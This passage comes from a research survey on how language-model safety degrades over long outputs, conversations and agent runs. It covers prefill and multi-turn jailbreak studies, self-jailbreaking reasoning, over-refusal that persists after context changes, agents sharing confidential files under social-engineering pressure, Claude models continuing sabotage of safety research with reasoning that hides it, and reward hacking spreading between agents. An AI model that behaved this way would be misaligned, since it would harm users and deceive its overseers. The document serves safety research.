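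Most of the benefit came from the first one to three reasoning steps. With the cue switched off after that, the rest of the reasoning usually stayed safe. The tendency to continue in the same direction, which keeps a model in a harmful answer, appears to keep it in a safe one too. A given model's ρ therefore depends heavily on the prefix, and a few added tokens can raise it from near zero to a high value.

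### Weaknesses of the prefill tests

A model may treat inserted text differently from its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied this with harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model always answered the same way, then inserted text arguing for the other option. When they inserted the text into the reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. When asked whether any of its output came from someone else, it correctly identified opposing text in only 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the text's position, though it never disowned text it had written itself. In a quarter of the cases where the text was inserted into the reasoning, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion.

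Such returns could make a model look safer than it is. If it abandons a harmful opening partly because the opening is out of character, it may be less likely to abandon one it wrote itself. In transcripts where an AI agent had already begun seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues could not check this figure against harmful transcripts written by Opus 4.5 itself, because it is hard to get the model to write them. Some of the 88% may reflect a general tendency to disown text, since the later Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on ordinary programming tasks.

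The bias could also run the other way, because a fluent, confident opening written by a model without safeguards may be harder to recover from than the hesitant one a safety-trained model would write. But the jailbroken models in Ghosal and colleagues' study also rarely returned to safety, even though they were continuing their own reasoning. Text from another model is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the low return probabilities.

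Searching 50 tokens for a refusal phrase is a crude way to detect a return to safety because it misses responses that go back to harmless advice without refusing, as the car-theft answer could have done by returning to steering locks. It also misses corrections that come after those 50 tokens. In a model that Peng and colleagues trained to recover from unsafe reasoning, 69% of the first self-corrections came after the first quarter of the reasoning the model added.

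The search also counts refusals that don't last. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports tests on a model fine-tuned on harmful data. For 68 requests, the model's initial preference for refusing was fairly strong (between 0.6 and 0.9), but 52 of the responses still became harmful. Harmful fine-tuning is a special case, but the result is a good reason to judge the whole continuation. Peng and colleagues judged the final answer, and Ghosal and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together.

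The openings are also more extreme than most natural deviations. After 500 tokens of detailed instructions, much of the harm may already have happened. None of these tests starts from a mild deviation in an otherwise permitted answer, such as the sentence that names a car's weak part, and ρ could be quite different in such cases.

A low ρ matters only if the model reaches a harmful prefix. For ordinary users, a very low rate of deviations can make up for a low ρ, but it gives no protection when an attacker chooses the prefix. Anyone who downloads an open model can write the start of its response, while companies that serve a model over the internet can refuse to accept prefixes from users. Jailbreak prompts can still lead to harmful prefixes in both cases, as the attacks on Gemma show.

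### Tests on frontier models in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, measures full-turn prefill susceptibility. An investigator model writes harmful turns in the tested model's voice, and a judge model scores how concerning the tested model's behavior is afterward. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 and less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In its earlier card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on prefill, though better on most other alignment measures. A newer model therefore does not necessarily recover better than its predecessor. The scores combine how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so they can be used to compare models but cannot be converted into a value of ρ.

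UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, placed Claude models partway through an agent run in which sabotage of AI research had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its visible output, so someone reading only the output could have missed the sabotage. UK AISI describes its methods as still in development and warns that models increasingly notice when they are being tested.

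These rates look much better than the 2025 results for long harmful openings, but the tests differ in a way that favors the newer models. In a full-turn test, the injected text is a finished message, so the model starts a new reply after a new assistant header. An agent taking its next action probably does the same. A similar change raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate from 15% or less to at least 90%. Anthropic calls making the model complete an unfinished message the more powerful technique, and has not made it generally available to outside users since Opus 4.6. A frontier model could therefore do well on full-turn tests and still have a low probability of returning to safety in the middle of a response.

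## Refusals in long reasoning, long contexts and long conversations

In a prefill test, someone other than the model writes the harmful opening. In ordinary use, the prefix instead consists of the model's own replies, the user's messages and any documents in the conversation. Safety often gets worse as this text gets longer, but in some studies refusals become more common.

At least four causes can produce the same decline in refusals. A very long context may make a model worse at everything, including refusing. The model may drift from a role that its developer or user gave it. The user may keep pushing, with new wording and reasons. And the model's own earlier concessions may make the next one more likely. Only the last is compounding in the strict sense, because one of the model's errors leads to another.

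| Cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The amount of irrelevant text | The request |
| Drift from a role | The role and the topic of conversation | The request and the length |
| Pressure from the user | The user's earlier messages | The model's earlier replies |
| The model's earlier output | The model's earlier replies | The user's messages and the length |

Few studies manage this separation, since all four usually change together in a real conversation.

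### Irrelevant text

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, came close to isolating the effect of context length. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with simulated tools, and inserted up to 200,000 tokens of filler after the task description. The filler was random tokens in the main results, and fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks in other runs. No user argued with the model, and the model had written none of the filler.

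| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as filler grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to about 10% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Roughly stable, with a jump near its context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

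The 10% figure for Grok 4 Fast comes from the paper's abstract. According to the results section, the rate halved, which would put it near 40%. The rate falls in both accounts.

The effect of length on refusals seems to depend on the model and the amount of text, so one model's curve is a poor guide to another's. Refusals fell steeply in one model and rose steeply in another. If length alone eroded refusal training, they should have fallen in every model, perhaps at different speeds. The trend also reversed within a single model, as GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate came down again at 800,000 tokens.

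GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may have been a kind of confusion unrelated to safety, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect something similar. This would not rescue the general law, though, because the same doubt applies to Grok 4 Fast's drop in refusals. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it was not carrying out the harmful tasks it had stopped refusing. Both models completed less of the harmful work as the filler grew. Companies' own filters may also have affected the results, because the researchers could reach the models only through online services.

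Length seems to matter more when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on requests whose harmful purpose became clear only from information scattered through a long text. The models usually refused the same requests when stated outright, but refused less often when they had to infer the purpose, particularly in longer contexts. In harmless versions of the task, they could often find and combine the information. More reasoning effort improved refusals only to a limited extent. This is a safety problem with long contexts, but it isn't compounding, because the model can fail without having made an earlier error.

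### Drift toward and away from the default role

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from the personality its developer specified. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Whether drift makes a model less safe depends on the personality it starts with.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, such as a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for everyday help, such as recipes or travel plans, in others. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and at each point asked the questions in XSTest, which include both harmful questions and harmless ones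 that sound alarming. They asked each question separately, so no harmful question or answer became part of the history.

At the start, models playing a character answered more of the harmful questions than the same models without one. As the dialogues went on, they refused more, approaching the refusal rate of the models without a character. Gemma-3-27B, playing the vampire, answered a question about killing someone painfully at the start but refused it after 102 rounds. The characters also became less distinct, and by the end the number of word patterns that distinguished their answers from the models' ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. Drift made these models safer because their default behavior was safer than their behavior in character.

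Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the instruction that describes the character. If so, a growing dialogue could also dilute a safety instruction in the same place, even if it leaves the effects of safety training intact.

A model can also drift away from its default behavior. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of three models while they played hundreds of roles and while they behaved normally. The average difference between the normal and role-playing activations gives a direction, and a model's position along it indicates how closely the model is behaving like its usual assistant character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it.

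In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within the normal range along this direction reduced the harm, which suggests that the drift contributed to it. The intervention does not show what caused the drift, because the prefix contained both the user's messages and the model's earlier replies.

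### Persistent users

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found large declines in the percentage of safe replies under sustained pressure. One copy of a model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals, one concerning medical advice and the other weapons, while another copy replied. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply. The longest conversations reached depth 101, which is the model's 51st reply because the paper counts each message separately. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

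| Model and topic | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The table gives the share of safe replies at each point, so this decline isn't just the growing chance of *at least one* unsafe reply. If every reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe, 90% of GPT-OSS-20B's 51st replies about medical advice would still be safe. Something in the conversation must therefore affect later replies.

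Most of the decline in that conversation came early, with GPT-OSS-20B losing 44 points over five replies and only 18 over the next 45. A two-state chain like the earlier one, now with a reply as the step, gives nearly the same numbers if a safe reply has a 16% chance of being followed by an unsafe one and an unsafe reply has a 6% chance of being followed by a safe one. Starting from 90%, the share of safe replies is then about 45% at the sixth reply and levels off at 27%. Because these chances stay constant, the model need not become weaker with every turn. It only has to be more likely to switch from safe to unsafe replies than back. Three data points can't confirm that the chain is right, though, and it doesn't show whether an unsafe reply causes the next one or whether the simulated user was simply more persuasive in some conversations.

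Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard to check whether the user's messages had become more harmful. It rated them as less harmful as the conversation went on, and roughly half or more as safe after about 30 to 40 messages, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This fits the idea that earlier concessions matter. But Salmani and Lewis point out that a harmless-looking follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal. The classifier may also judge a reply more harshly when the surrounding conversation is hostile. Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have separated the effects of length, pressure and the model's own output.

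*TAF-MED* (2026) reports on 4,000 three-turn conversations in which simulated users said they intended to treat themselves and asked for medical guidance. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Among the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 54% became unsafe on the second turn. Of the 1,350 that were still safe after the second, only 224 (17%) became unsafe on the third. The rate of new failures fell perhaps because the conversations most likely to fail had already done so. About 20% of the conversations that were unsafe on the second turn returned to safety on the third, but by then the user already had the unsafe guidance.

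The content of the user's message made a great difference. Of the conversations that had begun safely, 80% became unsafe when the second message compared the user with other people, and 22% did when it asked about pharmacies or how to obtain a drug. Both figures are for the same turn, so length can't explain the gap. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with children, response quality often declined from turn to turn on topics such as self-harm and family problems but was generally more stable for harmless prompts. This difference also counts against an explanation based on length alone.

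### Earlier replies as part of the state

The most direct attempt to measure the effect of conversation history is STAR, a framework by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They describe a conversation as

rₜ = M(Hₜ₋₁, pₜ), Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(pₜ, rₜ)},

where pₜ is the user's message at turn t, rₜ is the reply of the model M, and Hₜ is the history so far. The history determines a hidden state, and a boundary divides the states in which the model refuses from those in which it complies. This is the earlier idea of the prefix as a state, with turns in place of tokens. On this view, a conversation can cross the boundary even if none of its messages would be enough to cross it alone.

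In adversarial conversations of up to seven turns, the researchers got harmful answers to between 74% and 96% of the requests in a set called HarmBench, depending on the model. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. The more informative experiments kept the final message fixed and changed only the history. Reordering the earlier exchanges or removing some of them made the model less likely to comply. So did inserting a refusal, especially late in the conversation or in place of the opening exchange.

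The inserted refusals are good evidence that what a model has apparently written affects what it does next. Reordering or removing exchanges is harder to interpret because it alters the user's messages as well as the model's replies.

Other results suggest that accumulated history was only part of the reason for these failures. In tests of Llama-3-8B on a different set of requests, the full procedure succeeded 94% of the time. Removing the conversation history lowered the success rate by 25.5 points, the largest effect of any component, but repeated single messages still succeeded nearly 70% of the time.

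The model's internal activations show a similar pattern. Earlier research identified a direction in these activations that is associated with refusing. Llama-3-8B's position along it was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after the first turn of the adversarial conversation, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. Li and colleagues call this a monotonic drift, but about 94% of the drop came at the first turn, when the conversation had already reframed the request. They conclude that the opening moves the model across the boundary between refusing and complying, and that its own compliant replies then help keep it there.

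The procedure also controlled which of the model's replies stayed in the history. In an ordinary conversation they all stay, including the refusals, which would push the model back toward refusing. So STAR shows the effect a selected history can have, and ordinary conversations may well produce unsafe replies less often.

### Reasoning that leads out of a refusal

A model writes all the new text in a reasoning trace, without pressure from a user. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared models before and after developers trained them to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. On the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. The reasoning versions gave them 60% to 95% of the time, with no attempt by the user to trick them.

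Many of the traces contained an excuse for answering. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' credit card details might assume the user was a security professional testing a shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested this. Such an excuse is a deviation, though not harmful in itself. Depending on the model, excuses accompanied about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its trace.

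To test whether the excuses had an effect, Yong and Bach stopped the trace at the excuse in 102 examples. They then had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer made an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged. They measured how each version changed the model's activations along two directions, one associated with compliance and one with judging a request to be harmful.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
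|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This comes close to the test for compounding described earlier, since the two versions share the same request and preceding text. However, the experiment measured a change in activations, not how often each version led to a harmful answer. A separate experiment partly addresses this: when the researchers pushed the activations back toward "harmful" after an excuse, the model refused more often. This makes it likely that the excuses contribute to harmful answers, but not that they explain most of the difference between the original and reasoning versions.

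Some of the difference existed before the reasoning began. In s1.1-7B, one of the reasoning models, activations at the last token of the request already pointed strongly toward compliance, whereas in the original model they pointed strongly away from it. The mathematics training had therefore already shifted the model toward compliance. Yong and Bach also fixed the traces at 500 tokens, so their results show that a model can reverse itself quickly but not how the risk grows over tens of thousands of tokens.

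Adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples raised refusals above 95%, and the model did no worse on mathematics and science. About 37% of the safe outputs from models with this kind of training still contained an excuse, but the excuse no longer led to a harmful answer. The training seems to have worked largely by making the model robust to its own deviations, without eliminating them.

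### Refusals that persist too long

Earlier text can make a model more likely to comply, but it can also keep a model refusing when it no longer should. For example, an assistant might rightly refuse to remove a watermark from a photograph and then decline to draw an unrelated picture later in the same conversation. The refusals that Li and colleagues inserted had a similar effect, but it was desirable because the final request was harmful.

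In the role-play experiments, over-refusal rose over the course of the interviews but fell in the dialogues about everyday tasks. At the start of one interview, Gemma-3-27B, playing a character from a television drama about witches, answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show. After 102 rounds it refused, even though the question was about fiction.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) examined conversations in which users clarify what they want after the first reply. It attributes over-refusal to models' unwillingness to update on new information rather than a lack of ability. Starting with a firm refusal brought no lasting safety benefit, as conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores regardless of how safe the first reply was. A safer first reply did, however, predict a safer conversation overall.

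### What companies have measured and changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not identify which feature of long conversations was responsible.

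By October, OpenAI had assembled a set of long conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations. When users asked for suicide or self-harm instructions, the October version of GPT-5 was safer, and its safety held up better as conversations grew longer. Tests prepared in advance can still miss problems that appear only in long use, as OpenAI found in 2026 with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods.

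Anthropic tested its models on single messages and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 56% of the conversations. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6% on the single messages and 86% on the conversations. The gap between the two tests doesn't measure the effect of length, because the conversation test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and avoids over-refusing. Opus 4.5 improved by 30 percentage points in conversations and by 1.4 points on single messages, where there was little room left to improve.

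Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. On sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had not selected the sycophancy conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasized pushback, which users can find excessive. How well a model recovers in one area may therefore be a poor guide to how well it recovers in another.

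OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes changes for requests that look harmless unless the model considers earlier warning signs. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use these signs and added safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes that carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to another. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Without the starting rates, it's hard to know how much risk remains, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

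## Unsafe actions over long agent runs

An agent can cause harm without writing anything harmful, for example by emailing an ordinary sales report to the wrong person. Its actions also change files, permissions and accounts that it will use later. One error can therefore lead to another through these changes as well as through the prefix. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because most studies report only how many runs have failed by a given length.

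### Unsafe completions in BLINDSPOT

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as workplace assistants with simulated tools, while another language model played the user. In one scenario, a finance analyst asks for a summary of a confidential quarterly report, which company policy permits. Later the analyst asks the assistant to send the report to an outside consultant, which requires a manager's approval, and says that management has already agreed. If the assistant refuses, the analyst tries a different justification. The run is an unsafe completion if the assistant shares the report without valid approval. The benchmark has 35 scenarios and 22 kinds of attack, and its runs average 14.7 turns.

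Asif and colleagues also ran the attacks with limits of one, four and eight turns. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of attacks that led to an unsafe completion.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
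| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

Every model did worse with more turns, but the choice of model mattered more than the length of the run. Mistral Large 3 failed nine times as often in a single turn as GPT-5.6 Sol did in a full run. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a low failure rate, but it refused 17% of the harmless tasks, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the runs in which the model first refused the unsafe request, 27% still ended in an unsafe completion for GPT-4o, 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

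Some of these numbers are inconsistent. The paper reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused and then failed in 4% of the attacks, but failed in only 2% overall. It also reports that Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% of the harmless tasks and wrongly refused 10%, which adds up to more than 100%. Either these results come from different sets of runs or the paper contains errors. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, though the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4o is probably real.

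Much of the risk came from the user's ability to adapt. In a comparison experiment, the simulated user could not see the assistant's previous reply, so it could not respond to a refusal. GPT-4o then failed in 11% of the attacks instead of 22%. All 13 models failed more often against the adaptive user, by a factor of 1.6 to 4. The assistant's own earlier replies were part of the conversation in both cases, so the difference comes from user pressure rather than compounding.

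GPT-4o also failed more often when its actions had lasting effects on the environment. In the full version of the test by Asif and colleagues, an approval could expire or an earlier action could change what was permitted later. In a text-only version without lasting effects, GPT-4o's failure rate was 15%, 7 points lower than in the full version. Part of this gap may come from better detection, because the full version records what the assistant did as well as what it wrote, and a judge that read only the final response missed 22% of the unsafe completions. Attacks that combined several individually plausible tool calls were the most successful against every model, so a run can become unsafe without any single step that looks clearly wrong.

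### The hazard per turn

GPT-4o failed in 5% of the one-turn runs. If its hazard were 5% on every turn, the share of failed runs after t turns would be 1 − 0.95ᵗ. The table compares this with the observed results and with a mixture in which 17% of attacks have a 20% chance of succeeding on each turn and the other 83% have a 0.5% chance.

| | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | 14.7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
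| Hazard of 5% for every attack | 5% | 19% | 34% | 53% |
| Mixture of two constant hazards | 4% | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, observed | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |

The observed rates are far below what a constant 5% chance of failure per turn would produce. Among runs that were still safe, the average chance of an unsafe action fell from 5% on the first turn to about 2.2% per turn on turns 2 to 4, 1.7% on turns 5 to 8 and 0.9% after that. The totals therefore show no sign that failures speed up as a run gets longer.

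They also don't show that GPT-4o became safer during a run. As in the earlier example of risky and less risky requests, a mixture of constant hazards can produce the fall by itself, and this mixture matches the observed totals almost exactly.

Repeated runs support this explanation. When Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and attack ten times, GPT-4o failed at least once in 51% of the combinations. Its single-run failure rate was 23%, so if all combinations had been equally difficult, about 93% would have produced a failure within ten runs. The mixture gives about 60%. Because the combinations differ so much in difficulty, a hazard that rises within each run could also produce the observed totals.

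Another problem is that the one-turn result may measure how GPT-4o responds to a blunt request, not what happens on the first turn of a long run. The simulated user's instructions include the maximum number of turns, and many of the attacks are supposed to begin with harmless requests, which a one-turn limit leaves no room for.

Asif and colleagues also plotted when failures occurred, and this curve looks quite different. No failures came in the first four turns, half had come by turn 11, and the last came on turn 19. But the curve is based on 16 unsafe runs, so the true share of failures by turn 11 could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The runs also open with harmless requests, which delay failure by design. We can't calculate a hazard from the curve because it leaves out the runs that stayed safe.

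### Two studies of task success

There is far more data on ordinary task success than on unsafe actions. The simplest prediction is geometric decay, in which every extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, as in LeCun's formula. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether agents follow this pattern.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task. In three of them, the model tracked account balances, a changing variable or a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed the next. Mittal found that a geometric curve fit better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

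Other results in the same paper do not fit a constant hazard. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. On the tool task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 steps. A constant hazard would predict about 76% with 16 steps, but the rate was 13%. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 15 runs at each length, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

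Mittal also projects success rates of 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100 steps, based on an average reliability of 61% per step. These projections don't follow from the geometric law, since 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reached the opposite conclusion based on 23,392 runs. They gave ten models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Average success was 76% for tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60% for 5 to 30 minutes, 51% for 30 minutes to 2 hours and 52% for longer tasks.

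Most of the data suggest that this decay is slower than geometric, although Khanal and colleagues argue that it is faster. They treat a long task as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, so it should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of those lasting 30 minutes to 2 hours. It succeeded on 22%. But when we apply the same calculation to all ten models, eight did better than predicted. The average across models was also well above the predicted 34%, and it did not fall any further for the longest tasks.

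Khanal and colleagues also note that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of a task in 1% of the short runs and 25% of the longest ones. They take this as evidence that an agent persists in its errors, but a simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

The two studies could disagree simply because they measure length differently. Mittal counted steps of the same kind, whereas Khanal and colleagues used the time a person would need. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. With partial credit, the average programming score fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, but the document score only fell from 0.74 to 0.71. A different mix of tasks would therefore have produced a different curve. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang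 and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable these agents will be.

Neither study measures safety. An agent that reports a wrong account balance has failed but has usually harmed nobody. When an agent loses track halfway through a harmful task, its failure makes the outcome safer, as happened with some of the agents given long irrelevant contexts. An agent that would otherwise fail can also succeed by taking a prohibited shortcut. We therefore can't derive a curve of unsafe actions from a curve of task success.

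### Errors planted in the history

Experiments that plant errors in an agent's history provide better evidence about compounding. In the one described earlier, from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the model kept a running total by looking up the number assigned to a new word on each turn and adding it. The researchers scored each addition relative to the model's previous total, right or wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

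For the largest models, errors in the history were a bigger problem than context length alone. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but their accuracy fell when it contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from next-token training, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

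The Qwen3 models that reason before answering may have avoided this problem because their reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting older turns helped models that did not reason first. Telling a model to check its previous answers was less reliable, partly because the checks used up the context and sometimes contained new errors.

Mittal found that shortening the context had the opposite effect, making success fall faster as the number of steps grew. The tasks probably explain the difference. To update a running total, a model needs only the latest total and the list of numbers. Mittal suggests that the agents with shortened contexts lost earlier reasoning they still needed. Deleting old turns therefore helps only if the remaining text contains everything the agent will need.

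The arithmetic task is very artificial, so the researchers also examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. These figures depend on subjective judgments about which error caused which, and the sample contained only failed runs.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) studied whether an agent returns to its assigned goal after another agent has abandoned that goal. The agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to favor low-emission companies. The study measured drift as essentially the share of money in stocks that didn't serve the assigned goal. Over 30 steps, all the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

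The researchers then had the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered fully. An agent's chance of recovering thus depends on the task as well as the model.

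In a more complicated version, the goal changed from low emissions to profit partway through. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recognized the new goal and invested new money correctly. But they often failed to sell the environmental stocks the fund already held, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget.

Unlike investing in low-emission companies, sabotaging safety research is clearly unsafe. In the tests described earlier, from AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, none of the four Claude models sabotaged research spontaneously, but three sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way. That is what compounding would look like, although the histories containing the sabotage came from a different model, and all four could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. AISI notes that an agent could inherit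 such a history in practice if a company uses several models on the same project.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams also see each other's mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Cheating was therefore prohibited, though not very harmful.

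Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Agents were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as problem difficulty.

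In a controlled experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably so high because the instructions for teams included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment where agents saw no cheats, adding this statement raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

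Vaid also presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. 72 of 84 agents (86%) then cheated, up from a starting rate of 44%, compared with all 84 when the cheat appeared to be a teammate's. This suggests that an agent's own prohibited action can make another more likely, at least when the first seems to have had no bad consequences.

Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label partly as permission. When they could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But agents can also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Catching an unsafe action is not enough if other agents can still read the example. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats from the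 record would stop the spread.

The effect carried over to new problems within the same conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Starting again with a short summary removed most of the effect, presumably because the cheat was no longer in the prefix.

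Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbors' unlabeled work, to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the following round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds. All the agents followed the rule on the next problem.

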